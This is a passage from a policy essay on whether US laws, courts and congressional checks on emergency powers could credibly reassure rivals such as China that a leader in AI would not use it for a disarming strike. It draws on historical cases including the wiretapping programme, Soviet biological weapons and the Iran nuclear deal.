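The ruling was a defeat for the president, who had to replace an apparently unlimited power with a small and temporary one. But the Court decided only what the statute allowed, not whether a trade deficit is an emergency. By then the government had collected illegal tariffs for about a year. It could refund most of that money, but no court could restore a nuclear arsenal that the United States had destroyed.

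Chachko sees the case as part of a wider change in how judges treat emergency powers. Courts also blocked Trump's 2020 orders against the video app TikTok and Biden's plan to cancel student debt, and they have required the government to notify alleged gang members before deporting them under a 1798 wartime law. She argues that this is partly because presidents have used these powers against Americans and large companies, who can afford good lawyers and use every argument American law offers. Foreigners with few ties to the United States have far fewer arguments available to them. American courts therefore give the least protection to parties like the foreign government that would suffer most from the breach of an AI ban.

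Chachko also proposes that when a president uses a broad emergency law in a new way, and a narrower statute normally governs the subject, judges should presume that the narrower one controls. Under this rule, a specific law on military AI would prevail over vague language in IEEPA. This is a reason to pass such a law even if its penalties are weak, though courts have not formally adopted the rule.

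### Whether law binds the executive at all

Legal scholars have long disagreed about which of these episodes is typical. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that legislatures and courts cannot control a modern executive, especially in a crisis, because legislators and judges have less information than the president, act later, and do not want to be blamed. Posner and Vermeule consider the National Emergencies Act and the War Powers Resolution failures.

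They argue that presidents are still constrained by their need for public support. A president with good intentions has a reason to accept limits voluntarily, for instance by appointing people from the other party, since this may persuade a suspicious public to trust the government with more power. On this view, an AI ban would matter mainly as a political gesture, and its strength would depend on how much voters cared.

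Goldsmith's *Power and Constraint* (2012) covers the same decade and finds that the president was watched more closely than any before. Judges reviewed detentions at Guantánamo Bay, the CIA's inspector general investigated interrogations, journalists published secrets, and military lawyers checked operations. Goldsmith argues that this pressure made the Bush administration change its policies and seek approval from Congress for several of them. In his view, these changes and approvals are a large part of why Barack Obama later kept so many of the policies.

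Both accounts fit the wiretapping programme. Its first two years match Posner and Vermeule's account, while the threatened resignations, the newspaper story and the eventual court orders match Goldsmith's. The scholars Saikrishna Prakash and Michael Ramsey objected to *The Executive Unbound*, arguing that presidents obey many laws they dislike and do not, for example, impose taxes on their own authority. Trump has since tried something very close to that, and the Supreme Court stopped him. But Michael McConnell, a former federal judge, writes in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* that executive power has only expanded since September 11.

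The disagreement matters less to a frightened rival than it might seem. The watchers Goldsmith describes took years to correct policies, which is too slow to stop a disarming strike. Posner and Vermeule rely on public opinion, but the public might well forgive a president who had won. On either account, the most useful limit for a rival is one that makes someone refuse before the strike.

### Emergency rules in other countries

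Nine out of ten countries have emergency rules in their constitutions that specify who can declare an emergency and what powers follow, according to the Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Policymakers* (2022). In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt tested whether such provisions help governments cope with disasters. Contrary to their expectations, they found that among natural disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, and the harm was larger where emergencies were easier to declare. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

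These are correlations, and countries that give their executives sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals and rescue services. Natural disasters are a poor guide to military crises, in which a few hours' delay could be fatal. Still, the finding weakens the usual argument against strict limits, which is that a government with broader emergency powers will keep its people safer.

China's constitution lets the Standing Committee of the national legislature decide whether to impose a state of emergency, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property. A rival of China would have little reason to study the exact conditions on these powers, since the Communist Party would decide whether they were met.

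### What AI changes

The most likely emergency in an AI race is an attack by the rival, which restraint is supposed to prevent. If a rival bombed American data centres, the president would have a strong constitutional claim to strike back, the seizure clause in IEEPA would apply, and few judges or voters would object. This is partly useful, because a rival that expects the limits to disappear after an attack has one more reason not to attack.

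But a dishonest president could also invent an attack, for instance by blaming an accidental fire at a data centre on sabotage. And if the rival has already decided to act, it might prefer to do as much damage as it could at once, because minor sabotage might free the leader from its limits without doing much to slow the leader's AI programme.

A president might also declare AI itself the emergency. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants advanced AI paused, has already declared it one, but as Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, only the president has that power. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make emergency powers normal before any emergency has happened. A president who took control of the strongest models to make them safer could also use them for military purposes.

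Speed is the next problem. The table shows how long some presidents acted under powers they lacked, or that judges said they lacked.

| Override | What ended it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of the steel mills | A Supreme Court ruling | Eight weeks |
| Emergency tariffs | A Supreme Court ruling | About a year |
| Emergency money for the border wall | A new president | Nearly two years |
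| Wiretaps outside FISA | A newspaper story, then court orders | More than five years |

A disarming strike planned by AI might be over in a day. The threatened resignations of 2004 were the only check in these episodes that worked within days, and they came two and a half years after the programme began.

AI could weaken that check too. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that human limits still constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes those limits. The wiretapping programme needed engineers, analysts, telephone companies and at least one willing lawyer. Officials with capable AI would need fewer people, and could get a legal opinion within minutes without relying on a lawyer who might resign or talk to a reporter. The AI would object only if someone had designed it to.

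It might be possible to design an AI model that would refuse to help attack a rival's independence, whatever the Office of Legal Counsel had concluded. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that define how a developer wants its AI to behave. But making models refuse reliably is an unsolved technical problem, and a government that had the weights could train the refusal away.

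### Drafting a law that is harder to override

Better drafting could persuade a rival to hold off even if overrides remained possible. In the earlier example of layered limits, a rival facing three independent limits would hold off if the chance of one override removing all three fell from 20% to about 14%.

An AI law should give the president no power to suspend it, but other statutes could still override it if they apply "without regard to any other provision of law". When Congress revised FISA in 2008, it added that only an express statutory authorisation could create another exception, in response to the claim that a vote for war had implicitly permitted wiretaps. An AI law could copy that wording, state that IEEPA, the Defense Production Act and the military construction law create no exceptions, and require any later exception to mention the AI law by name. These provisions would not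 bind a president who claimed that the Constitution overrode the law, but the president would have to rely on that claim, which is much weaker than claiming an exception under another statute.

The Cato Institute wants emergency declarations to expire after about 20 days, and new uses of IEEPA after 90 days, unless Congress approves them. Either chamber could then end an emergency by not approving it, whereas Congress now needs two-thirds of both chambers to end one. Senator Mike Lee, a conservative Republican, proposed a similar measure in 2019. According to The Fulcrum, 12 of the 14 members of a Senate committee supported it, but it did not become law. Diamond expected Trump to veto any such reform. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin 2026) nonetheless urges Congress to use its present opportunity to begin reform.

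Short deadlines can work even when a president dislikes them. In August 2025 Trump took control of Washington's police under a law that allows this for 30 days. He threatened to declare a national emergency if Congress did not extend the period. He let it expire, although the city's mayor had by then promised to keep cooperating. A 20-day deadline would be much too long to prevent a strike, but it would do more against slower overrides, such as taking over an AI company or building a data centre outside the key-holders' control.

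Expiry dates should apply only to the exceptions to a limit. Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* recommends that laws passed in response to a crisis last four to five years, which is sensible for new powers. But if a ban on disarming strikes expired after five years, the rival would have reason to fear a strike after that date.

The wiretapping opinion would have been harder to defend if Congress had read it. A 2002 law already requires the attorney general to tell Congress when the Justice Department stops enforcing a statute because it thinks the statute unconstitutional. Lawyers can avoid this requirement by interpreting the statute so narrowly that no conflict arises, as Yoo did with FISA. An AI law could require the government to send Congress any opinion that narrows the ban before anyone acts on it. It could also bar defendants from using an undisclosed opinion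 as a defence to a criminal charge. Judges might hesitate to punish a junior officer for following official advice, but people who weren't sure they were protected would have a reason to ask who else had seen the opinion.

A government can reasonably keep secret the parts of a legal opinion that describe a particular operation. It has little reason to withhold the parts that only explain what a public law means, and it could usually publish them.

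American courts hear a case only if the person bringing it has standing, which requires a concrete injury. The challenge to the wiretaps failed for this reason. Congress cannot abolish the requirement, and it is unlikely to invite China to sue. But it could give legal rights to people whom an override would injure directly, such as a company ordered to surrender its weights or a key-holder whom the government bypassed. It could also authorise either chamber of Congress to sue. An appeals court allowed the House of Representatives to sue over the border wall in 2020, although the Supreme Court later set that ruling aside because the dispute had ended.

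Even a quick lawsuit is very slow for a military crisis. Anthropic, for example, won its first order against the Pentagon 17 days after it sued. The right to sue would be far more useful if the government had to notify the key-holders and wait for a judge's decision before going ahead, except during an attack on the United States or an ally.

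## Whether rivals notice domestic limits and believe them

An AI law passed by Congress that no president could easily override could reassure a rival only if the rival's officials noticed it and believed that the Americans were complying. There is little direct research on how governments react to another country's domestic limits. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on threats, archives that show how leaders judged their enemies, and the American decision to give up biological weapons, which Soviet officials distrusted.

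### Experiments on foreign audiences

In Patell and Guest's model, the rival knows exactly what penalty the leading state would face for breaking its promise. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested whether ordinary people recognise such penalties in another country. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a dispute in 2035 over an American military base abroad. In some versions, the leader of a neighbouring country threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing when the United States stayed. In others, the leader made no threat. Respondents judged whether that country's people would approve of how their leader had handled the dispute. The empty threat lowered expected approval by 28.6 percentage points.

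The results were similar whether the story described a democracy or a dictatorship. The expected fall in approval was 27.1 points for a democracy and 30.0 for a dictatorship, a difference that was not statistically significant. The threat also made respondents more likely to expect an attack, by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship. Americans apparently think a foreign leader can get into trouble at home for backing down, whether or not the country holds elections.

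This is mildly encouraging for a state that wants to bind itself, but the experiment was about threats, and its respondents were members of the public who had just read a plain summary of the threat. A foreign ministry would have to notice one statute among everything the American government says and does. Takei and colleagues themselves cite historical evidence that Nikita Khrushchev paid little attention to John F. Kennedy's domestic position during the Cuban missile crisis, even though Kennedy had committed himself on television.

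Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether people believe the costly signals they receive. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016), participants who cared more about winning were more willing to pay for a signal, but paying did not make the other side more likely to believe their threats. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* reports an experiment in which members of Israel's parliament did respond to both sunk costs and tied hands. The strength of their response depended much more on their general outlook on foreign policy than on their military or political experience. A law might therefore persuade some of a rival's leaders but not others.

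Promises of restraint may also be harder to believe than threats. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment in which Americans took the mobilisation of even a small part of a foreign army as a credible sign of hostility, but did not take the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. If Chinese officials share this bias, the line about "global military preeminence" in Slotkin's bill could influence them more than all of the bill's bans.

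### How leaders and intelligence services judge intentions

In *Knowing the Adversary*, Yarhi-Milo examined how Britain judged what Nazi Germany wanted in the 1930s, and how the United States judged what the Soviet Union wanted during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. After reviewing more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, Yarhi-Milo found that political leaders and intelligence services relied on different evidence.

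Leaders trusted their own impressions of the people they met. Neville Chamberlain kept believing Adolf Hitler's personal assurances until Germany invaded Czechoslovakia in March 1939. Reagan changed his mind about Soviet intentions partly because of private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev. Intelligence services judged intentions mostly by counting weapons. Britain's military chiefs inferred Germany's plans from the speed of its rearmament, and American analysts inferred Soviet plans from the growth of the Soviet nuclear arsenal.

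A domestic law is the sort of dry, abstract evidence that leaders tend to neglect, and it doesn't change the number of weapons, which analysts tend to focus on. The analysts' reasoning could also be circular. American intelligence analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions. A Chinese analyst who assumed that the United States wanted dominance might likewise guess that it had secret data centres, then treat those data centres as proof of that aim.

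People who already distrust an adversary are the hardest to reassure. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, never stopped believing that the Soviet Union was expansionist, despite Gorbachev's concessions. Yarhi-Milo explains that hawks can dismiss a concession as a trick, or as something the adversary did for its own domestic reasons. The domestic explanation would be largely correct for the current American bills, whose sponsors were thinking of accidents and surveillance. Yet a rival could find that reassuring, because a law with supporters at home is harder to repeal than one passed to please foreigners.

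These were all cases of democracies judging dictatorships, and none involved a law, so any lesson for Beijing is a guess. Reagan's change of mind suggests that a concession persuades best when something vivid accompanies it. For a law that requires a vote before an attack, the vivid event might be a legislature turning down a leader who wanted to attack, as the House of Commons did in 2013. A government can't stage such a refusal in advance, but its president could explain the law to the rival's leader in person, which would at least make it hard to overlook.

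### The end of the American biological weapons programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. It destroyed its stocks over the next few years, with American and foreign journalists watching. Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

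The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, while it was agreeing to the ban. Kenneth Alibek, second in command of the programme's civilian arm before he defected, told Congress that Soviet officials debated what to do with the programme after joining the convention and then intensified it (Alibek 1998, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*). By the late 1980s it employed more than 60,000 people and held hundreds of tons of anthrax.

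*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that all the former weapons scientists interviewed for a history of the Soviet programme had been required to attend KGB briefings. The KGB told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to as well. Some of the scientists thought this was crude propaganda. Senior intelligence officials must have had reports that the American programme was over, but they would not necessarily have passed them on, and military intelligence habitually exaggerated American strength to get money for new weapons.

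In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former American weapons facilities that were being converted into cancer laboratories. The conversion had barely started, and Petrovsky later complained about the "superficiality" of the visit. A longer tour would not have removed the suspicion in Moscow that the Americans had closed their government laboratories and moved the weapons work to universities and private companies. A Chinese official could suspect the same about military AI, with more reason, because private companies already build the strongest American models.

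Soviet readers may also have misjudged what Americans published. In 1970 a US Army journal carried an article called "Ethnic Weapons", about pathogens that would harm only some races. Zilinskas notes that in the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea. Chinese analysts could make a similar mistake if they assume that the US government approves of what American writers say when they advocate an AI "monopoly".

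American agencies made the distrust worse. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell it that a secret offensive programme continued. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that it did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the convention. But according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), the history he wrote with Zilinskas suggests the false stories may have encouraged the Soviet effort. Either way, a government that wants rivals to believe in its restraint should find out what its own intelligence agencies are telling them.

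Distrust was probably not the main reason the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leadership, wanted money for modern biology and reportedly saw that he could get it only by promising weapons. He is supposed to have said, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The armed forces also wanted any technology that the Americans might have. A more convincing American renunciation might therefore have changed nothing. But it could have helped the Soviet officers who thought biological weapons were pointless for a country with a large nuclear arsenal. Zilinskas thinks claims about secret American work made such officers easier to persuade.

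Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme by executive decision, and Congress did not make biological weapons a federal crime until 1990. An earlier statute would have made it harder for a later president to restart the programme. But Moscow suspected that the Americans had never stopped, and a statute could not have proved that they were obeying it. The Soviet Union belonged to a treaty banning biological weapons and violated it from the day it took effect in 1975. Western governments had no firm proof of this until the director of a Soviet laboratory defected in 1989.

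### What inspection would have to add

Patell and Guest divide verification into two problems. The rival must be confident that the AI systems it knows about can't or won't help to subjugate it, and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. Confirming the first is hard because the government could retrain a model after the inspectors had gone. Confirming the second might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States to rule out a secret data centre.

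A hypothetical example shows why the second matters more. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the leading state has a secret programme, which it would certainly use. An inspection with a 50% chance of detecting such a programme finds nothing. The rival should then lower its estimate to (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7), or about 18%. If a second, independent inspection of the same kind also finds nothing, the estimate should fall to just under 10%, which the rival in the earlier example of layered limits would tolerate.

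If inspectors may visit only sites the leading state has declared, they might have just a 10% chance of finding a secret programme. One clean visit would then lower the rival's estimate of the chance that such a programme exists only from 30% to 28%, and it would take thirteen to bring it below 10%. Even that assumes each visit is an independent chance of discovery, which repeated visits to the same buildings are not.

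Inspectors could focus on whether a legal limit is working. They could confirm that key-holders exist, that officials consult them, and that the records of what an AI system did are complete. They would also have to be free to report problems publicly, because a rival would learn nothing from an inspector who could complain only to the president. But these inspections would reassure the rival only about the systems the limit covered.

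Russia's later conduct shows how inspections can fail. Alibek testified that the Soviets hid what evidence they could when American and British inspectors came in 1991. In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its military laboratories too, but talks on how to do it dragged on until 1996 and then stopped. According to Leitenberg, three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

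Inspectors had more success under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. They watched missiles being destroyed and monitored the gates of a missile factory in each country. Missiles are large and easy to count. AI programmes, like biological weapons programmes, are harder to inspect, although a big data centre is difficult to hide because it uses so much electricity.

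Openness also has dangers for the leading state. Inspectors might learn how to build better models, and a list of data centres would help anyone planning to bomb them. A neutral organisation could carry out the inspections and report only its conclusions, but then the rival would have to trust that organisation.

### Whether democracies keep their promises better

A rival that can't verify everything will also consider how reliable the leading state has been. Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that a country's promises are more believable when its legislature takes an organised part in making them. Winning over legislators slows an agreement down, but the bargaining shows other governments what the country is really prepared to do. Some of her evidence came from the European Union, where countries whose parliaments closely supervised negotiations, such as Denmark, tended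 to implement the agreed rules better.

Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009) studied how military alliances fared between 1919 and 1989 when new leaders took office. In non-democracies, a new leader who depended on different social groups from the previous one was more likely to violate the country's alliances. In democracies, such changes made little difference. This helps an American promise of restraint, because one of a rival's main worries is that a peaceful president will give way to an aggressive one.

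Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, however, argued in 2004 that shifting majorities make democracies less dependable, and found that democracies were less likely than other states to fight for an ally that had been attacked. But a promise to join a war is different from a promise not to start one. Voters who are reluctant to die for an ally may be equally reluctant to attack a rival, so part of what makes democracies less reliable allies could make them better at restraint. Shifting majorities would still make their promises less dependable. Democracies may also choose their promises more carefully than other states do, in which case their record is weak evidence of whether they would keep one as demanding as giving up dominance.

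The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal probably matters more to a present-day rival than any of these studies. President Obama made the 2015 deal without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty, and majorities in both chambers opposed it. That March, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's foreign minister dismissed the letter as propaganda. President Trump withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

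The senators had described American law accurately, and Trump could withdraw without breaking any law. The promise was weak because the legislature had not joined in making it, which fits Martin's argument well. But legislative approval does not always help. The Senate voted 88 to 2 to approve the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and in 2002 President George W. Bush left it without asking Congress, by giving the six months' notice the treaty required. A statute on AI would be stronger than either agreement if a president could escape it only by persuading Congress to repeal it.

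### How Beijing reads American law

China's government has commented much more on American laws about Taiwan than on bills about military AI. It has always rejected the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, under which the United States provides Taiwan with defensive weapons. Chinese officials complain that Washington uses this domestic law to avoid keeping its promises to China. They are therefore used to seeing American statutes as excuses for breaking commitments, and a law presented as a guarantee would have to overcome that view.

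Chinese officials say they do not accept the separation of powers as an explanation for American behaviour. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, planned to visit Taiwan in 2022, the Biden administration said that Congress was an independent branch and the president could not forbid the trip. Chinese officials replied that Congress was part of the US government and had to honour the government's commitments. If they meant it, they would be unlikely to expect Congress to stop a president from attacking China.

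They may not have meant it, because Beijing had good reason to hold the president responsible whatever it privately believed. China has many specialists on American politics, and its government has learned from experience that Congress matters. In 2005 the state oil company CNOOC abandoned its bid for Unocal, an American oil company, after an outcry in Congress. Chinese diplomats have since put more effort into lobbying legislators, presumably because Beijing thinks Congress can affect policy.

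The TikTok ban gives rivals reason to doubt that a president would enforce an AI law. In April 2024 Congress voted to ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. Trump then declined to enforce it for about a year while his administration arranged a sale. His attorney general assured technology companies that they would face no penalties, reasoning that a sudden ban would interfere with the president's national security duties. Chinese officials were happy to see this law go unenforced, but they also watched a president set aside a clear and recent statute on national security grounds, and they could expect a president to do the same with a ban on attacking China.

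A Chinese analyst who saw American companies as an extension of the state, as some military researchers have, would not count them as independent key-holders and so would be less likely to believe limits that depend on them. Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon are some evidence that the companies are independent, and a rival's analysts could follow the cases in public court records.

### Whether China could bind itself

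If China led in AI, the United States would need reassurance, and Chinese law would offer very little. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party through a commission that Xi Jinping chairs, and the courts answer to the party too. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then China's chief justice, publicly condemned judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. No one outside the party could enforce a statute against using AI to subjugate other countries.

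China once tried something similar over Hong Kong. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, it promised that the territory would keep its own system for fifty years after the handover in 1997, and in 1990 China's legislature wrote the promise into a domestic law, the Basic Law. However, that law gave the legislature's Standing Committee the final power to interpret it. In June 2020 the committee imposed a national security law on Hong Kong without a vote in the territory's legislature. Beijing says this was consistent with the Basic Law, while Britain called it a clear breach of the treaty. Hong Kong still has its own currency and commercial courts, so the promise had some value, but China abandoned the parts it found politically inconvenient 27 years before the promise was due to expire.

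Chinese law can make a threat more believable. The Anti-Secession Law of March 2005, which passed by 2,896 votes to 0, commits China to use "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are exhausted. It leaves the decision to the government and the military commission, which need only report promptly to the legislature. Foreign governments took the law seriously, and it contributed to the European Union's decision to shelve plans to lift its arms embargo on China. They could believe it without trusting Chinese courts because it directed the party to do what it already said it would do, whereas a law of restraint would have to stop the party from doing something it wanted to do.

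Public opinion might provide some of the pressure that courts do not. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) found in survey experiments that Chinese citizens disapproved when their government explicitly threatened force and then did nothing. But they approved of vague threats that the government did not carry out, and they were more content with restraint when the government said that restraint would bring success later. Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston (2018) found that Chinese leaders could make backing down in a dispute with Japan more acceptable by appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation or by turning to the United Nations. Backing down in response to American military threats was much less popular.

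These results suggest that a Chinese leader who wanted to keep a promise of restraint could probably defend it at home, at least if it did not look like a surrender to Washington. They offer little evidence about a leader who wanted to break one, since neither study covered a government that attacked after promising peace. A government that controls the news could also call such an attack self-defence, and few Chinese citizens would hear anyone dispute it.

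The party elite is a more plausible check. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that most kinds of autocracy can generate audience costs as large as a democracy's, provided that elites can punish the leader and foreigners can see that they can. Xi has made such punishment less likely. By January 2026 his government had expelled or begun investigating five of the six generals who joined him on the military commission in 2022. American officials who follow these purges would have trouble naming anyone who could punish Xi for breaking a promise.

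China's longest-standing promise of restraint, its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, is not backed by a statute. China made the pledge in October 1964, when it tested its first nuclear weapon, and American officials have long doubted it. Admiral Charles Richard, then in charge of American nuclear forces, told senators in 2020 that he could drive a truck through the policy, and Pentagon reports have suggested that Beijing would consider using nuclear weapons first if a conventional defeat threatened its survival. The officials' doubts have a precedent, since the Soviet Union made the same pledge in 1982 and the Warsaw Pact kept rehearsing early nuclear strikes.

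For decades, though, the pledge matched what outsiders could observe. China had a small arsenal, and analysts believed that it stored most of its warheads away from its missiles, which is poorly suited to a surprise attack. The doubts have grown as China has built hundreds of new missile silos, even though the wording of the pledge has not changed. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. A Chinese promise about AI would be harder to check against outside evidence, because satellite photographs can show missile silos but not what a data centre is being used for.
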